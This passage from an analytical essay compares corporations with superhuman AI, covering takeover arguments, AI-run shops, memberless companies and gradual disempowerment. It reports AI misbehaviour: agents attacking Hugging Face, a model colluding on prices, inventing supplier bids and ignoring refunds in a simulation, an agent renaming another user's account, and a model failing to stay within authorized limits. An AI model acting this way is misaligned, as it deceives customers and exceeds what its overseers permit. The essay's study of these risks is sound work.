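The explanations differ more clearly about the distant future. Kuipers suggests that a long-lived company with coastal property could justify large investments against climate change. A company planning for its own survival over a century should have made those investments early, while executives who expected to leave within ten years had little reason to. Corporate neglect of long-term risks therefore fits executives' incentives better than a survival drive. The oil industry is a less useful test, because delaying climate laws may have served the companies as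 well as their executives.

ExxonMobil's scientists also published some of their projections. Five of the 12 documents that Supran and colleagues identified were peer-reviewed papers, three of which appeared after 1995. A single agent that wanted to hide what it knew would be unlikely to publish it in scientific journals. ExxonMobil looks more like an organization in which scientists did research, executives protected the business, and nobody reconciled the two. A group whose public claims contradict its own research fits poorly with List and Pettit's standard that an agent keeps its judgments consistent.

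But a company's board sets its chief executive's pay incentives, and French would count that decision as an act of the company. If the board rewards a high share price over three years, the company will tend to pursue one, whatever its founders intended and whoever is chief executive. Incentives therefore help a company keep its goal, much as instructions to staff help it keep a refund policy.

When a government decides whom to punish, it matters whether the fault lies with the company's procedures or its executives. A fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders and may not affect the executives who chose the conduct. If the procedures are at fault, dismissing those executives will achieve little, because their successors will face the same pressures. The rules on leaded petrol restricted the product, so they worked whether the fault lay with Ethyl or with the people who ran it.

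## Whether corporations are a good guide to superhuman AI

People have drawn three different conclusions from the likeness between corporations and AI:

1. The survival argument: firms already outperform any single person and humanity has survived them, so it will probably survive superhuman AI too.
2. The misalignment argument: firms pursue profit at other people's expense, so we should expect AI systems to pursue the wrong goals as well.
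3. The distraction argument: firms are doing harm now, so worry about future AI draws attention away from the real danger.

The comparison with corporations can weaken the argument that AI could take over. If firms are badly misaligned and people have survived them anyway, misalignment may be less deadly than that argument assumes.

### What a firm can do that a person can't

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could be superhuman, summarized in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, even if it thinks no faster than they do.

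Firms come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, though he reserves the term for something much more powerful than today's organizations. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

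How much it helps to add people depends on how hard the problem is for one person. If each physicist had a one in a thousand chance of finding the theory, ten thousand of them working independently would almost certainly find it. If each had a one in a million chance, the group would have about a 1 percent chance. A quality superintelligence would matter most for problems like this, where hiring more people hardly helps.

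Yudkowsky makes a similar point with games in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could not have played much better than its strongest player, so it would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles adds that a team of fairly good players who share control of one army in the strategy game StarCraft will lose to a single very good player.

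In 2016, however, Google DeepMind beat one of the world's best Go players with a program it had built, AlphaGo. Whether a company is limited to its staff's abilities therefore depends on whether we count its computers as part of the company.

Without such machines, a firm can do more than one person but cannot produce an idea that is too hard for all its members. Somebody understands each part of an airliner's design, for example. One reader of AISafety.info's article suggested that ordinary minds, organized cleverly enough, could imitate a greater one. This is possible in principle, since people with pencils can carry out any computer program. But a billion people each doing one calculation per second would need about 23 hours to match one second of work by a good graphics card.

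### People have survived corporations

Hanson made the best-known version of the survival argument in 2023. In passages quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that large organizations are in effect "super-intelligences" compared with individuals, yet competition between them keeps them tolerable. He expects AI to develop in the same setting. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes his forecast of "lawful capitalism", in which many organizations supply many AIs, and law and competition push them to give customers what they want. In his forecast, some firms would cheat or pollute, and the AIs in a firm might occasionally stage something like a coup, but people as a whole would do fine if each firm was only a small part of the world.

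AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* also treats organized groups as historical cases of people creating, and trying to control, something that routinely outperforms individuals. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, goes further, claiming that organizations already improve their own intelligence by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. Muehlhauser had objected that no organization is better than people at everything, including composing music. The post answers that an oil company doesn't need to compose music, so we should judge it only by the skills its goals require. Despite its title, the post concludes that people should worry about any such organization whose motives are very unlike theirs.

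Grace tested the takeover argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" and found that most of it still worked. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they gain power. Yet we don't generally expect them to end human life. She concluded that the argument proves too much unless its proponents can identify something that makes corporations safe but would not apply to AI. She suggested that corporations might be safe because they consist of people who can restrain them, because they are not clever enough, or because they are not coherent enough.

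Yudkowsky points out that a person can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and that companies usually plan less well than their cleverest employee. He adds that companies operate among rivals, governments and trading partners whose staff think as fast as theirs do. These limits may explain why people have survived corporations, but a much faster and cleverer system with no human members would not have them. Grace is still right that the usual statement of the takeover argument leaves out this explanation. Once we add it, the argument depends on how far AI systems will exceed firms, which we can't learn from comparing them with corporations.

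The fact that humanity has long survived companies is also little evidence about how dangerous AI would be if it turned out to be different from them. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that superhuman AI would be enough like a company to be safe, and you think it would otherwise have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 2 percent. Another century without a company destroying the world would barely change that figure, because the uncertainty is about whether AI is enough like a company.

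Hanson and his critic disagree mainly about whether one AI system could pull far ahead of all the others. Hanson thinks it would have to keep its key innovation from its rivals, become better in nearly every important field and solve enormous problems of internal coordination, all before its owners noticed. The critic answered that a superintelligence could do all this. In the comments, Hanson replied that this answer assumes its conclusion, since a system cannot use superintelligence to hide its growth before it has any. That is a good reply, but owners can also miss the signs without being outwitted, as OpenAI did two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

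The danger may exist even without a single leader, since competition protects people only if the competitors don't join forces. *Why not wait on AI risk* points out that people such as Paul Christiano worry about AI coups even though they expect progress to be fairly smooth.

### Six differences between firms and AI systems

Yudkowsky writes that speed "does not parallelize", so a company thinks no faster than its staff. AI systems already do some work faster than people. Chan and colleagues estimated that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. At 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a current model, that takes 83 minutes, which is about six times as fast as a person working an eight-hour day. At that rate, a two-month lead would give a developer the equivalent of a year's thinking. At a thousand times human speed, it would give more than 160 years' worth. Experiments,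 factories and courts would still take as long as they do now.

Firms also have to train each new employee. *What fully automated firms will look like* calls this a "terrible handicap" of human learning, because nobody can copy one brain's contents into another. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a reader commenting on Grace's essay imagines a Manhattan Project in which every worker had von Neumann's and Einstein's knowledge and skills. This answers part of her claim that one genius adds little to a large project. But copies of an AI also share its faults. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model. The coups Hanson describes would be much more dangerous if most firms relied on the same model, since the conditions that set off one coup could set off the others.

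Large groups of people spend much of their time keeping each other informed. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) argues that people can compute far more than they can communicate, so most of what they work out stays in their heads, whereas computers can pass on results about as fast as they produce them. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about how much this helps. In a well-designed database, the total amount of communication grows only slightly faster than the number of machines. If it grows as n log n, going from a thousand machines to a million doubles the communication per machine. If everyone had to consult everyone else, the communication per member would rise a thousandfold. Other commenters objected that many problems are harder to divide up, and that signals between distant machines can't travel faster than light. Today's AI agents mostly communicate in written messages,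 as people do, and their coordination in the Hugging Face attack was often clumsy.

Yudkowsky thinks firms show little interest in improving how they think. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be late, and he suspects that the results embarrass managers. A firm also can't rewrite its employees' brains, whereas AI systems can help to train their successors. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps them secret until it can take over the world. Hanson says an investor should be sceptical, because bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. But UberTool's human staff would be one of the limits on its growth, and AI that did all the research would remove that limit.

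Employees can also refuse orders. Yudkowsky writes that even a tobacco company consists of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. Because companies act through people, the law can also deter them by punishing individuals. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the people who arranged it would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to shareholders.

It is less clear how well the law could restrain AI. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* says that if a household robot stabs its owner, the family can sue the manufacturer, and manufacturers will learn to build safer robots. But this works only if the AI doesn't bypass or destroy the legal system. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to become subjects of the law in practice, and to use contracts and courts themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*,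 argue that existing law would worsen a conflict between people and misaligned AI. An AI system that cannot own anything or enforce a promise has little to lose by fighting, so they propose giving such systems some of the rights that companies have, including the right to make contracts and hold property. Kuipers (2012) likewise wanted society to define the rights and responsibilities of corporations. If AI systems owned property, courts would have something to take away from them, but misaligned systems would also have resources to use.

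| Difference | Large firm | AI systems | Effect on the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinks no faster than its staff | Several times faster at some work, perhaps much faster later | Weakens the survival and distraction arguments, because governments would have less time to correct mistakes |
| Copying | Has to hire and train each employee | Can run as many copies as the computers allow | Weakens the survival argument, because rival firms' systems could fail together |
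| Coordination costs | High, and they rise with size | Low in principle, but still considerable in July 2026 | Weakens the survival argument if costs fall; weakens the misalignment argument where corporate harm comes from poor communication |
| Ability to redesign itself | Can change its rules and software, but not its employees' brains | Can help to train successors | Weakens the survival argument; also weakens the misalignment argument, because developers can retrain a model far more thoroughly than a firm can retrain its staff |
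| Dependence on human staff | Needs people, who can refuse or inform the police | Needs people for power and repairs, but not for each decision | Weakens the survival argument; strengthens the misalignment argument, because firms do harm even though their staff have consciences |
| Exposure to law | Courts can fine it and imprison its managers | Courts can punish only its owner or developer | Strengthens the survival argument while the owner stays in control; weakens the distraction argument, because laws that bind companies also bind AI developers |

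Five of the six rows count against the survival argument, but several describe abilities that AI systems only partly have. The survival argument is much stronger when applied to the next few years than to a superintelligence.

### Whether misaligned firms foretell misaligned AI

Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* responds to a scenario in which people press a button whenever an AI gives a right answer. The AI tries to get as many presses as possible, so it eventually kills everyone and presses the button itself. The blog post compares this to the pursuit of profit, which for a long time nearly matched the goal of improving people's lives but was never the same. In its account, companies first made money through better products, then found they could also make it by reshaping the world to suit themselves.

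Corporations are a good illustration of how a proxy goal can go wrong, but "misaligned" can mean acting against society or acting against an owner. When ExxonMobil cast doubt on climate science, it harmed the public, but there is little sign that its shareholders objected. An AI system that did the same would be serving its owner at society's expense. The takeover argument depends on a system that also acts against its owner. Companies can betray their owners too, as Enron's executives did before it collapsed in 2001, but they do so because managers have interests of their own. AI systems would get the wrong goals from their training, and we can learn almost nothing from the history of companies about how often that happens.

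*The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") describes corporations as AIs built out of people that are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up. Some corporate harm comes from this, as when engineers know about a fault but directors never hear of it. An AI system with better internal communication would not make that mistake, though it might do harm knowingly.

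Corporate harm also does not imply catastrophe. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage, but also "a great force for good". Corporations have to sell people something, and they depend on workers and courts. The misalignment argument is therefore good reason to expect AI systems to serve the companies that own them, even when this hurts others. Tests of AI systems are better evidence about whether the systems will disobey those companies.

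### Whether the worry is a distraction

Chiang's claim that fear of AI is really fear of capitalism is the best-known form of the distraction argument. Alexander objected to its amateur psychology as well as its use of analogy. As a psychiatrist, he had seen a patient say that her husband hated their children. People decided she was projecting her own feelings, then learned that the husband was abusing the children. Alexander also imagined a writer arguing that, because Hollywood stars worry about global warming and Hollywood has a harassment problem, the real danger is Hollywood. That argument fails because the behaviour of people who worry about a risk is no evidence of its size.

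Alexander said he would answer Chiang's argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one. A reader of Slate Star Codex replied that Chiang already had, when he wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could equally well be a helpful genie or a mathematician proving theorems nobody understands. Other readers thought this was more reason to worry. They argued that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be surprising if most of them were safe, and that a harmless mathematician in one laboratory would not stop someone else from building a dangerous system in another. They are right that not knowing what form a superintelligence would take is not reassuring, but it doesn't show that danger is likely either.

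Yudkowsky calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable. This is a little too strict, because someone can accept both dangers and still ask which deserves more money. If tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels keep causing 19 million deaths a year, they will cause about 1.4 billion by 2100. A 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone alive today means about 400 million expected deaths. On this crude count, the four products are worse. But the companies aren't responsible for all of those deaths, and many of the people who die are old. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. Which danger deserves more money depends on how much future people count, and on how much good the next million dollars would do in each field.

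Another of Alexander's readers pointed out that the organizations most likely to build a dangerous AI are companies that put money first. People who want companies to answer to the public therefore have a reason to care about AI safety, and vice versa.

Hanson gives a different reason for not working much on AI control yet. He thinks such work is most effective when it draws on experience with systems in use, and that nobody in 1500 could have worked out how to control twentieth-century organizations. He would rather save the resources or spend them on better control of existing ventures. His critic replied that people in 1500 did not face possible extinction within a decade or two. By October 2026, Hanson's condition had also largely been met, because developers could learn from systems in use, some of which had broken into other companies.

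### Markets and ministries as information processors

All three arguments treat firms and AI systems as agents, unlike the economist Brad DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*. Like Stross, DeLong speaks of "slow AI", but he applies the term to markets, bureaucracies, democracies, professions and ideologies as well as corporations, all of which process information and coordinate people who will never meet. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi see language models as the latest of these systems. They compare all of them to shoggoths, monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rebelled against the alien race that created them. In a 2025 article in *Science* with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they argued that large models are better understood as cultural and social technologies, like writing or markets, than as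 intelligent agents.

In Friedrich Hayek's classic 1945 example, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. None of them needs to know about the mine, and the market has no beliefs about tin and no wish to save it. A language model similarly condenses what millions of people have written into a form that others can use. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) study what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can record knowledge that used to exist only in workers' heads and can process far more information than a manager can. Hayek thought central planning failed because nobody could gather that knowledge in one place. If AI can gather it, control over decisions may move within companies and in society.

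Systems without goals can still do terrible harm. DeLong's examples include the bureaucracy of the Holocaust and the body counts by which the American military measured success in Vietnam. Shalizi wrote in 2010 that the Singularity had already happened, in the industrial revolution, and had left people living among huge inhuman systems that treat them as disposable. On this view, the likeness between companies and AI doesn't depend on whether either has a mind, so List's tests for agency are irrelevant to the comparison.

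But although a market as a whole has no goals, its buyers and sellers do, and without those goals there would be no prices. Individual goals also mattered in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' message board was a kind of bureaucracy, and its rules help explain how hundreds of agents together achieved what no single agent had planned at the start. To explain why so many joined in, we also have to mention what each was trying to do. Farrell and Shalizi's description therefore fits a language model that answers questions better than an agent that works on its own for days. DeLong seems to allow for this when he writes that the new shoggoths are fast and "potentially" autonomous.

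A takeover in the usual sense requires an agent that is trying to take control, but people could lose control without one. If every bank and ministry let AI make its decisions because its rivals did, voters and managers might no longer be able to change the results. They would then have to change the rules under which all the banks and ministries compete, as regulators did with leaded petrol, because switching off one disobedient machine would not help.

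## Companies run by AI systems

In 2012 Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders. He thought companies might plausibly work towards this if they valued people's work only for what it produces. Productivity compares the value of a company's output with the cost of its materials and labour, so a company can often raise it by cutting jobs. Shareholders can threaten a company's existence if many of them sell at once, so the company has to persuade them to stay invested. A company without shareholders would not face that pressure.

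Whether a company can operate without owners is mainly a legal question. Operating without workers is mainly a technical problem, which researchers have studied since 2025 by letting AI systems run small businesses.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

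The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced the end of discount codes but offered them again within days. On 1 April it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

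According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), the second phase went better. Claudius now ran on newer models, kept records of its customers and could always see what it had paid for an item. It had shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and now rarely made a weekly loss. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. This fits Kuipers's view that a company does part of its thinking through fixed procedures.

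Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee warned them. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

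Many of the customers were trying to trick the shop, so its profits are a poor guide to ordinary trade. Futurism reports that when *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested a similar shop with a starting balance of $1,000, the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the shop ended in financial ruin. A real shop would have fewer customers playing tricks on it, but it would also have to deal with some determined thieves.

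### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs also built a simulation, because nobody can rerun the same month in a real shop with a different shopkeeper. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and must deal with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

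In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street and could email one another under false names. They soon began coordinating their prices. Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, a record for this version. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Its balance isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because rivals take some of the customers.

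The typical failure had almost reversed in a little over a year. Anthropic thought Claudius lost money because its training had made it too eager to help, whereas Opus 5 made money by cheating people. Opus 5 may have behaved worse because it was playing a game with no real victims. But a shopkeeper that cheats customers to raise profits serves its owner's goal at other people's expense, much as ExxonMobil did. Better performance would not correct this fault and might make the cheating more profitable.

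*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on office work, which involves more varied tasks. It simulated a software firm with its own files, chat system and AI-played colleagues, and gave agents 175 separate tasks, such as arranging a meeting room or analysing a spreadsheet. The best agent completed 24 percent, and a later version of the paper reported 30 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents couldn't close a pop-up window. One failed to find the colleague it needed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and each succeeds 30 percent of the time, the project succeeds about once in 400 attempts. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores understate what current systems can do.

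AI agents do better when someone else has set up the market. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them, and nobody intervened once trading began.

### A real shop with human staff

Andon Labs moved from one office vending machine to shops and cafés within about a year, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna had up to $100,000 to spend and instructions to make a profit. The division of work shows how far the shop still was from Kuipers's company:

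| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Providing the money and signing the lease | Andon Labs |
| Getting permits | Luna, with help from people |
| Choosing the name, logo, interior and stock | Luna |
| Hiring | Luna chose two people; Andon Labs employs and pays them |
| Planning shifts | Luna, which forgot to schedule anyone for opening day but got an employee to come in at the last minute |
| Taking payment | Luna, which customers call from a tablet |
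| Physical work in the shop | The two employees |

In August, Luna, an AI store manager, decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs said it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a person, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that people had to remind Luna of the lateness policy it had written, then reviewed its decision and carried it out. The episode is better evidence that a company will let an AI system recommend a dismissal than that the system can manage staff alone.

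The San Francisco shop run by Luna, an AI agent, has to cover rent of $7,500 a month as well as wages and stock, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which its makers thought unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). In September a visiting journalist found the shop without customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks, when curiosity and news coverage would attract customers whoever was in charge.

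The founders of Andon Labs say they want to find out where AI managers fail before other companies start using them, and the company doesn't intend to build a chain of shops. The trials suggest that an AI system can already make most of a small shop's everyday decisions, though not well enough to keep it in business without help. A purely online business wouldn't need anyone to stack shelves, so Kuipers's guess that finance would come first still seems reasonable.

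### A company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already allow a company with no owners. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of business whose owners are called members. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, quotes the four steps from a summary by another law professor, Lynn LoPucki:

1. One person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
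2. The member and the company adopt an operating agreement, which sets out how the company will run.
3. The agreement requires the company to do whatever a piece of software decides.
4. The member withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

The software controls a company, which is already a legal person, so it can use the company's rights to own property, make contracts and go to court without becoming a legal person itself. Bayern's example was a program that runs a Bitcoin vending machine business. Yampolskiy adds that the program needn't be intelligent, since a few lines of code would be enough.

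LoPucki thought such companies would be unusually hard to deter, because no controller would fear prison or disgrace. They could also multiply, since forming a company in some places takes an hour and costs $70. A program could have copies in three countries, and a court that closed one would not affect the others. Yampolskiy also worries about their wealth. He calculates that a million dollars invested for 150 years at past rates of return would grow to 1.6 trillion. That requires a return of about 10 percent every year and a company that survives the whole period. If half of such companies disappeared every ten years, as ordinary listed ones do, only about one in 33,000 would last 150 years.

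The main legal objection is that an LLC without members may not survive for long. Under the uniform act that many American states have adopted, it must normally dissolve after 90 consecutive days without a member. Two LLCs that owned each other might avoid this, but a judge could refuse to recognize the arrangement. An ordinary corporation would be no easier for an AI system to run, since Delaware requires directors to be human.

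Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny personhood to things such as animals or rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. Denying personhood to AI doesn't clearly block Bayern's method, because the legal person is the company. Requiring every company to have a human owner or manager would address it more directly.

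In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) thinks states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so for now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay for the injuries it causes, but the car would have no money to compensate the victims. He would rather strengthen the duties of the people behind AI systems and require them to have enough money or insurance to cover the harm those systems cause.

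### A-corps

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think holding humans liable will not be enough. Their paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a household that asks an AI system to speed up its internet connection. The system makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Months later, the police arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which of them decided to use the contractor's connection, or whether they count as one agent or dozens.

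Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new type of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and a contract or payment would count as the company's act only if it carried the certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other agents. A court could then trace a harmful act to the A-corp, take money from it and, where appropriate, hold its owners responsible.

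The proposal is also meant to influence the AI systems directly. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its manager would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of resources, leaving those that act as coherent agents. The reasoning requires AI systems to respond to incentives, but not to be conscious.

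This is a good answer to Chesterman's car if the A-corp has enough money to pay. But a company with $10,000 in computing credit could do millions of dollars of damage, so the law would still need to require insurance. Fines would also have little effect on agents that don't expect to need the money. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, gave up their own chance of success to help others. The argument from selection is even weaker. Ordinary companies that have survived for decades are as likely to disappear the next year as young ones, so competition may not select among A-corps as reliably as proposed.

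People would own every A-corp, so it would fit only half of Kuipers's description of a company. Kolt points out that entrepreneurs can already delegate market research, product design and investor presentations to AI agents without supervising each step. A court can identify the human founder of such a company, but it may be hard to hold the founder liable for decisions nobody saw.

### Institutions that no longer need people

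*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore put pressure on an institution by striking, resigning, shopping elsewhere or refusing orders. As AI systems take over people's work, institutions can ignore that pressure.

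Strikes could put much less pressure on governments if AI reduced the share of income that goes to wages. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of a country's income. If half of all workers go on strike, output falls by roughly 30 percent, and probably by more, because many machines stand idle. If AI has cut the wage share to 5 percent, the same strike would reduce output by about 2.5 percent, and a government could wait for it to end.

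No one has to want this result. A bank that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps a human army may fear a rival with an automated one. The effects reinforce each other. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, or even extinction, if institutions no longer protected what people need to live.

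Companies run by AI systems would combine the risk from companies with the risk from AI. Even if each system did exactly what its owner asked and each company stayed within the law, the economy as a whole could move further from what people want. The corporations Kuipers feared still relied on human knowledge and imagination, and AI would remove that reliance.

An economist might answer that people would still own the companies. Retired people with investments live well without working, and an A-corp would also pay its profits to human owners. This helps people who own shares, but many people own almost nothing except their ability to work. Ownership also depends on courts and police, so it is safe only while the government continues to care about the owners.

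People could also still vote. Democracies pay for the care of children and the very old, who produce little, which shows that institutions can serve people whose work they don't depend on. But children and pensioners have relatives who work, and pensioners vote in large numbers. We don't know how a democracy would treat its citizens if hardly any of them worked. Oil states are a discouraging comparison, because governments that depend on oil revenue have often been less accountable to their citizens, though Norway shows that strong institutions can prevent this.

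Another objection is that well-aligned AI would solve the problem. People could ask their own AI systems to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them organize. If the systems refused or lied, that would be ordinary misalignment, and the new argument would add little. The objection is partly right, but obedient systems don't remove the conflict between their owners. A company's AI might warn its managers that automation was weakening everyone's bargaining power, and the managers might automate anyway because their competitors were doing it.

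The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, including the work of supervising AI. Luna still needed people to remind it of its own lateness policy. Past automation created new jobs as it removed old ones, and AI may do the same. Gradual disempowerment convincingly explains why people's influence could shrink, but nobody has shown how far it would shrink or how likely the worst outcome is. Power might also pass to a few very rich people rather than away from humanity altogether, which would be bad in a different way.

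### Whether AI developers can stop

AI developers are a useful test of these ideas because many of their leaders say they fear the technology they sell. If competition controls companies, those leaders should find it hard to act on their fears.

Anthropic's safety policy fits that prediction. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it will no longer pause if it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change reflects the competitive pressure Vinge described. Anthropic's managers chose it and could reverse it, so the company isn't beyond their control, but they would face the same pressure when deciding whether to do so.

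The pauses of 2026 fit the prediction less well. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

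A firm that nobody could stop would not have done these things. The shelved release is the stronger example, because OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product after its own tests, before the model had harmed anyone in public. But a company whose agents have broken into another firm risks lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, so even managers who cared only about money might have paused. A developer that stayed paused for a year while its rivals took its customers would be stronger evidence that a firm can be stopped.

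On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An agreement among rivals is the right kind of remedy for a race, because each can accept a burden if the others share it. But without penalties, a signatory that falls behind can stop complying. The accord is therefore weak evidence either way. It shows that the companies will promise to restrain themselves, and its value depends on what they do when keeping a promise would hurt their business.

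Developers may also find it harder to suspend their AI systems as they automate more of their work. Anthropic says Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research. A company that suspends its most capable models for safety reasons also loses part of its research capacity, including systems it might want to use to find the fault.
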